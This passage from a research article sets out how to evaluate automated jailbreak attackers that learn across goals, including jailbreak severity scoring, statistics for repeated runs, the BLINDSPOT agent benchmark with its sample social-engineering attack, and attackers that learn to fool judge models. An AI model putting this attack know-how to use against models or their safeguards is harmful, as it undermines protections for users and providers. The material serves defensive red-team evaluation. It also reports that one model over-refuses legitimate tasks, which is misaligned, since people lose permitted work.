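- *Breadth* is the number of different tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability gets no points for breadth.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, assuming that they already know the technique.
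- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work gets none.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for example, a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Breadth therefore counts directly toward the rating, and it is close to what FAR.AI means by "universal", though Anthropic sets no percentage. The scale also partly counts reuse by other people, since a jailbreak that is public and easy to operate scores higher than one only its inventor can use. But none of the four scores depends on whether the jailbreak works on other companies' models. A technique that transfers widely deserves a higher rating, because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another.

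A jailbreak's rating can change over time even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain and the overall level would both be zero.

Other developers may adopt something similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a framework that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework resembles the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

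Automated attackers make discoverability the hardest of Anthropic's four scores to keep up to date. A system like Anvil may need only a weekend to find a jailbreak that would take a specialist months. Outsiders don't have Anvil, but as comparable attackers spread, many jailbreaks that now get no points for discoverability will deserve some.

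## How to test a model against an attacker that learns

Neither public ranking tests an attacker that learns during the test, so developers who want to know what learning adds have to measure it themselves. Kurakin and colleagues and the MemoAttack study came closest to isolating that effect, because both ran the same attacker with its memory on and off. A fuller test extends that comparison to four *arms*, the medical term for groups in a trial that get different treatments.

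### Four arms on the same goals

All four arms use the same test goals, target, safeguards and judge. They differ only in what the attacker can do and what it knows when it starts.

| Arm | What the attacker does | Memory at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Sends one prepared prompt per goal | None |
| Memoryless | Adapts within each goal, up to a set number of calls | Empty for every goal |
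| Practised | Adapts in the same way, with the same number of calls | Lessons from practice goals on this target |
| Imported | Adapts in the same way, with the same number of calls | Lessons from practice goals on other models |

The evaluator freezes the practised and imported memories before the test goals begin, to separate the attacker's earlier experience from what it learns during the test. Another run without the freeze can then show how much the attacker keeps learning.

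The gap between fixed prompts and the memoryless attacker reflects both adaptation and extra tries. To separate the two, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unmodified requests as many times as the attacker may call the target. This baseline can be strong. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its answers unusually random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same requests, with a slightly different judge.

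The gap between the memoryless and practised arms measures how much an attacker gains from experience with this target, and the gap between the memoryless and imported arms measures how much it gains from experience gathered where the target's provider can't see it. The two can be very different. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, lessons from an older model gave the stronger attacker almost nothing, while learning from the target added 30 points, so a developer who tested only imported lessons would have concluded that memory was useless.

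The memoryless attacker needs the same underlying model and starting instructions as the others. It also needs enough randomness in its wording that a new attempt doesn't repeat the last one. The attacks AutoDAN-Turbo was compared with may have lacked that randomness.

The practice goals have to be separate from the test goals. AdvBench contains near-duplicates, which Nguyen and colleagues avoided by using a reduced set of 50 requests. A random split of the full list would put similar requests in both sets, and the attacker could look up a prompt that had already worked. A second test, with whole categories of harm held back from practice, would show how well what the attacker learned transfers to new categories.

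### Counting the practice calls

With equal calls per test goal, the practised attacker still has an advantage, because it has already called the target many times during practice. The total must include those calls, because the attacker has to pay for them, the provider has a chance to notice them, and the memoryless attacker could have used them as extra tries. If practice takes 3,000 calls and the test has 100 goals, the memoryless attacker should get 30 more calls per goal.

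Suppose that learning costs L calls and then saves s calls on each goal. The attacker has recovered the cost after

n = L / s

goals. Take some invented numbers. The memoryless attacker needs 50 calls per goal, the practised one needs 20 after 3,000 practice calls, and one with a free imported memory needs 35. The practised attacker saves 30 calls per goal, so practice pays for itself after 3,000/30 = 100 goals. The table shows the total calls to the target.

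| Number of goals | Memoryless | Practised | Imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3,020 | 35 |
| 10 | 500 | 3,200 | 350 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 23,000 | 35,000 |

Practising on this target takes 60 times as much effort as attacking directly for someone with one goal, but it cuts the total effort by more than half for someone with a thousand. Using imported memory takes the least effort for anyone with fewer than 200 goals. A developer worried about a lone user with one dangerous question should therefore look mainly at the memoryless and imported arms. The practised arm matters more for organised misuse, or for someone who intends to share the results.

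This arithmetic assumes that the attacker would succeed with or without practice. If a goal can't be reached without practice, even an attacker with only that goal might make the 3,000 calls.

The number of attempts saved also depends on how the evaluator counts failures. If each failure counts as the full 80 attempts, MemoAttack makes up for its 1,145 practice attempts after about 48 goals, as calculated earlier. If only successful goals count, the averages that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report imply about 86 goals. The second method understates how many attempts the memoryless attacker uses, because it leaves out the goals on which that attacker used all 80 and failed. Counting every goal is fairer, as long as the evaluator also reports the success rates. RedEvoAgent's learning runs far outnumbered its test cases, which shows how much practice an attacker can use.

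### Why one run is one observation

With fixed prompts, each goal is a separate trial, so 100 goals provide 100 independent results. When the attacker learns, the results are no longer independent, because what it discovers on one goal changes its chances on later ones. Freezing the attacker's memory before the test doesn't fix this, because the results on all the test goals then depend on the same practice run.

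Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in half of all practice runs the attacker finds a strategy that works almost everywhere and ends up with a 90% success rate, while in the other half it misses the strategy and ends up with 30%. An evaluator who makes a single run with 100 test goals and uses the usual formula for the margin of error will report either 90% ± 6 points or 30% ± 9 points. The average over many runs is 60%, outside both ranges. JailbreakSkill's late breakthrough against GPT-5.4 suggests that such sudden jumps do happen.

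The evaluator therefore has to repeat the whole process, including the practice, starting each time from an empty memory. If the success rates of R complete runs have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of their average is σ/√R. In the example, σ is about 30 points, so the standard error is still almost ten points after ten runs. The individual results are also worth publishing, because the average of 60% isn't typical of either kind of run.

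Each repetition should also put the goals in a different order. Most of the evidence for this comes from AI agents that learn ordinary tasks, not from attackers. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) changed the order of five learning episodes while keeping the tests, settings and random seeds the same. A different learning method came first in each of the three orders. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), the results of an agent without memory varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between orders, while those of agents with memory varied by up to 4.4. The best agent with memory still beat the one without memory in every order.

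The order in which an attacker gathers its successes doesn't always have a large effect. Guo and colleagues found that it made little difference for their attacker, which targeted programming agents. But an evaluator can't know whether order matters without trying several.

Tests of an attacker that learns can copy designs from recent studies of learning agents. *AgentStream* (2026) averages its results over three orders of the same tasks. *EASE* (2026) uses six orders of 120 tasks and starts each with an empty memory. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) has the most careful design, with 27 runs in which each of nine task families comes first three times. It estimates uncertainty by drawing complete runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average 50,000 times. Drawing individual tasks instead would treat them as independent and make the result look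 too precise.

The same study also uses a sign-flip test, which would suit the four arms. The evaluator gives the memoryless and practised attackers the same test goals in each run and subtracts one success rate from the other. If memory made no difference, each result would be equally likely to favour either attacker. Five runs would then all favour the same attacker 2/2⁵ = 6.3% of the time, and six runs would do so 3.1% of the time. The test therefore needs at least six complete runs to meet the usual 5% threshold, however many goals each run contains.

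In the MemoAttack evaluation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a 21-point gap between their attacker with memory and the same attacker without it. They give a probability of about two in a hundred million that chance would produce this difference. That calculation treats the 150 goals as independent, and the variation they report is between three groups of goals, not between repeated runs. The gap probably wouldn't disappear in a second run, but these results don't show how much it would change.

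### Learning curves

A final success rate can greatly understate the effect of memory. With the full 80 attempts per goal, memory raised MemoAttack's success rate by 21 points. After only 20 attempts, it had succeeded on 90.0% of goals with memory and 20.7% without, a gap of 69 points. The version without memory later succeeded on many of the goals it had missed, but the earlier figures would matter much more to a provider that suspends accounts after a few dozen suspicious calls.

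An evaluator needs two curves. The first shows the success rate against the number of calls allowed per goal, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. The second shows the number of calls used per goal against the number of goals the attacker has already worked through. If the goals are run in only one order, the second curve could fall because the attacker is learning or because the easier goals came later. Averaging over several orders largely removes that ambiguity.

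The second curve also gives a better estimate of when learning pays off, because the saving per goal is rarely constant. If the memoryless attacker needs c₀ calls per goal and the learning attacker needs c(i) on its i-th goal, learning has paid for itself at the first n for which

[c₀ − c(1)] + [c₀ − c(2)] + … + [c₀ − c(n)] ≥ L

In its 400-goal run, MemoAttack used 987 attempts on the first 50 goals. Since the memoryless attacker averaged 40.7 attempts per goal, the break-even point is about 54 goals. This is slightly later than the 48 implied by the overall averages, because MemoAttack needed more attempts per goal early in the run. Including practice, it averaged 42.6 attempts per goal after 50 goals and 17.0 after 400.

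### BLINDSPOT: ten runs of the same attack

Repeated runs are also useful when testing against attackers that don't learn. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as tool-using agents in settings such as finance and office work. A language model plays a user who tries to get the agent to break a rule, over about 15 turns on average. For example, the user may ask the agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and claim that a manager has already approved this. A program checks what the agent did, and other models or people judge the unclear cases.

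The benchmark pairs 35 scenarios with 22 attack families where the two are compatible. *Fail@k* is the share of these pairs in which the agent breaks the rule at least once in k complete runs, which makes it a form of ASR@k where each attempt is a whole conversation. The last column below shows the Fail@10 we would expect if every pair had the same chance of failure in each run, independent of the other runs and equal to the first-run average.

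| Model | Fail@1 | Fail@5 | Fail@10 | Ten runs with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 28% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 42% | 51% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 81% | 87% | over 99% |

A single run misses many weaknesses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, ten runs found almost four times as many vulnerable combinations as one. But attack success rates rose far more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. The same was true when Gray Swan repeated injections against Claude Opus 4.5.

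Asif and colleagues also tested a version of the attacker that couldn't see the agent's replies. Seeing the replies raised the rate of broken rules for all 13 models, from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o, which is further evidence that adapting within a goal matters. But the attacker carries nothing from one run to the next, so BLINDSPOT measures persistence and adaptation but not learning across goals.

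Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary. For every model, Fail@1 is exactly one percentage point higher than the overall rate of broken rules, which is odd because the two figures count different things and random variation should have made the difference larger for some models than for others. Until somebody repeats the test, the general trend deserves more trust than the exact percentages.

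All four arms should copy BLINDSPOT's practice of pairing some attacks with similar requests that the rules allow. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 4% of the attacks but completed only 74% of the matching legitimate tasks, while Llama 3.3 broke them in 7% and completed 98%. Without the legitimate tasks, an evaluator couldn't distinguish a robust model from one that refuses too much.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

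A judge's errors do more damage when the attacker learns, because the attacker may learn to cause them. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, a trained classifier counted 62.7%, and a language model with detailed instructions counted 2.7%. Translation ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. They checked 50 of Vicuna's answers by hand and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. An attacker that learned from the first judge's scores would soon use translation for everything and report near-perfect results without obtaining any real help.

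Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the size of such errors when there is one answer per goal. If α is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected measured rate is

h·α + f·(1 − α)

Suppose the attacker's true success rate is 40% with or without memory, and the judge accepts 80% of real successes. Without memory, the judge also wrongly accepts 5% of failures, so the measured rate is 35%. If the attacker learns to write prompts whose failures fool the judge 20% of the time, the measured rate rises to 44%. These invented numbers show how memory could raise the measured rate by nine points without changing the true rate.

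Using the same judge in every arm isn't enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that judges become less reliable when the attack, the target model or the kind of request changes. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

The judge that guides the attack shouldn't also decide the final score, and people should check a sample of answers from each arm. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 for each new attack or defence. In a check of this size, three outside experts scored 100 answers without knowing the scores given by MemoAttack's judge. The judge came within one point of their average, on a ten-point scale, for 92% of the answers, but all 100 came from one target. For a learning attacker, the sample should also include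 answers from late in the run, when its strategies may be quite different.

### Common limits on the attacker

Results from different laboratories are comparable only if the attackers face similar limits. When Nguyen and colleagues let one attack try once and a second run five parallel searches, the second led 64% to 32%. When they allowed the first five tries and the second only one search, the first led 66% to 16%.

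Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a common set of rules for comparing attacks. The attacker can send only text that passes a filter for unusual combinations of words, set to let through 99.9% of ordinary text. They measure effort by the total number of computing operations, including those the attacker runs on its own machines. They also adapt each attack to the filter before comparing it with others. Without that adaptation, the filter would have looked like an excellent defence. It stopped the original version of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random-search attack, which had succeeded 89% of the time on average across ten open models, but an adapted version still succeeded 82% of the time.

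Attacks also have settings, and researchers often publish only the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls for reporting the spread across settings and the share of goals that at least one setting achieves. Nobody can calculate that share from published averages, so evaluators need to release results for each goal. Those results would also let other researchers redraw the learning curves or correct for a judge's errors.

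### The case for cheap fixed tests

Testing this way takes many model calls. With the invented figures above, one run on 100 goals takes 5,000 calls for the memoryless arm, 5,000 for the practised arm and 3,500 for the imported arm, plus 3,000 to practise on other models. That makes 16,500 calls for one run and 99,000 for six, compared with 100 for the fixed-prompt arm.

Tests that need little computation are scientifically useful. Beyer and colleagues want larger test sets, but they accept that small ones let researchers with limited computing power try more ideas, and that 50 goals can be enough when an effect is large. Fixed tests are also easier to reproduce, because anyone can send the same prompts next year. A learning attacker's result depends on luck and on an attacker model that its maker may change, withdraw or, as with GPT-Red, never release. Researchers who use a fixed test still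 have to record the set-up, since Beyer and colleagues got success rates between 71% and 85% from one attack on one model with only small differences in number format, chat formatting and permitted characters.

Fixed tests also give every model the same questions, whereas an adaptive attacker tailors its questions to each model. BLINDSPOT provides some evidence that simpler tests can rank models well. A single run put the 13 models in the same order as ten runs did, and the attacker that couldn't see replies produced the same order as the adaptive one, apart from two ties. But these models ranged from very robust to very weak, which makes them easy to rank. The simpler attacks also came from the same families as the stronger ones, and even a single run was adaptive. When Wen and colleagues' attacker developed new strategies, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places in the ranking. A fixed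 test is good at separating weak models from strong ones but much less reliable for choosing between two strong ones.

The fixed test is best used to detect regressions, changes that accidentally make a new version of a model less safe. Suppose a developer sends the same 500 prompts to the old and new versions. The new version gives in to 15 prompts that the old one refused and refuses three that the old one answered. The attack success rate has risen by only 2.4 percentage points, but if the two versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A learning attacker whose results vary by several points from run to run would probably miss such a change. A developer can also run the fixed test on every new version and save the other arms for major releases.

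### What a failed attack can't show

If an attack succeeds on 30% of goals and the judge is accurate, an attacker with that budget can achieve at least 30% of those goals. A better attacker might achieve more, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the risk. If the attack fails on every goal, the lower bound is zero, a bound that holds for any model.

A long series of failed attacks puts an upper limit on that attacker's success rate, as FAR.AI's 1,000 failed random attacks did, but not on other attackers' success rates. Boreiko and colleagues give their attackers full access to the model's weights to estimate what they call an "empirical lower bound" on its safety, but that estimate still depends on the attacks they tried.

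The same caution applies when memory makes no difference. The target may have no weakness that many goals share, the attacker may have had too few successes to learn from, or its memory may work badly, as AutoDAN-Turbo's probably did in the 2026 retest. An evaluator can check for badly working memory by running the memoryless and practised arms on a weaker model that is known to fall to one strategy on most goals. If memory doesn't help there either, the problem is in the attacker.
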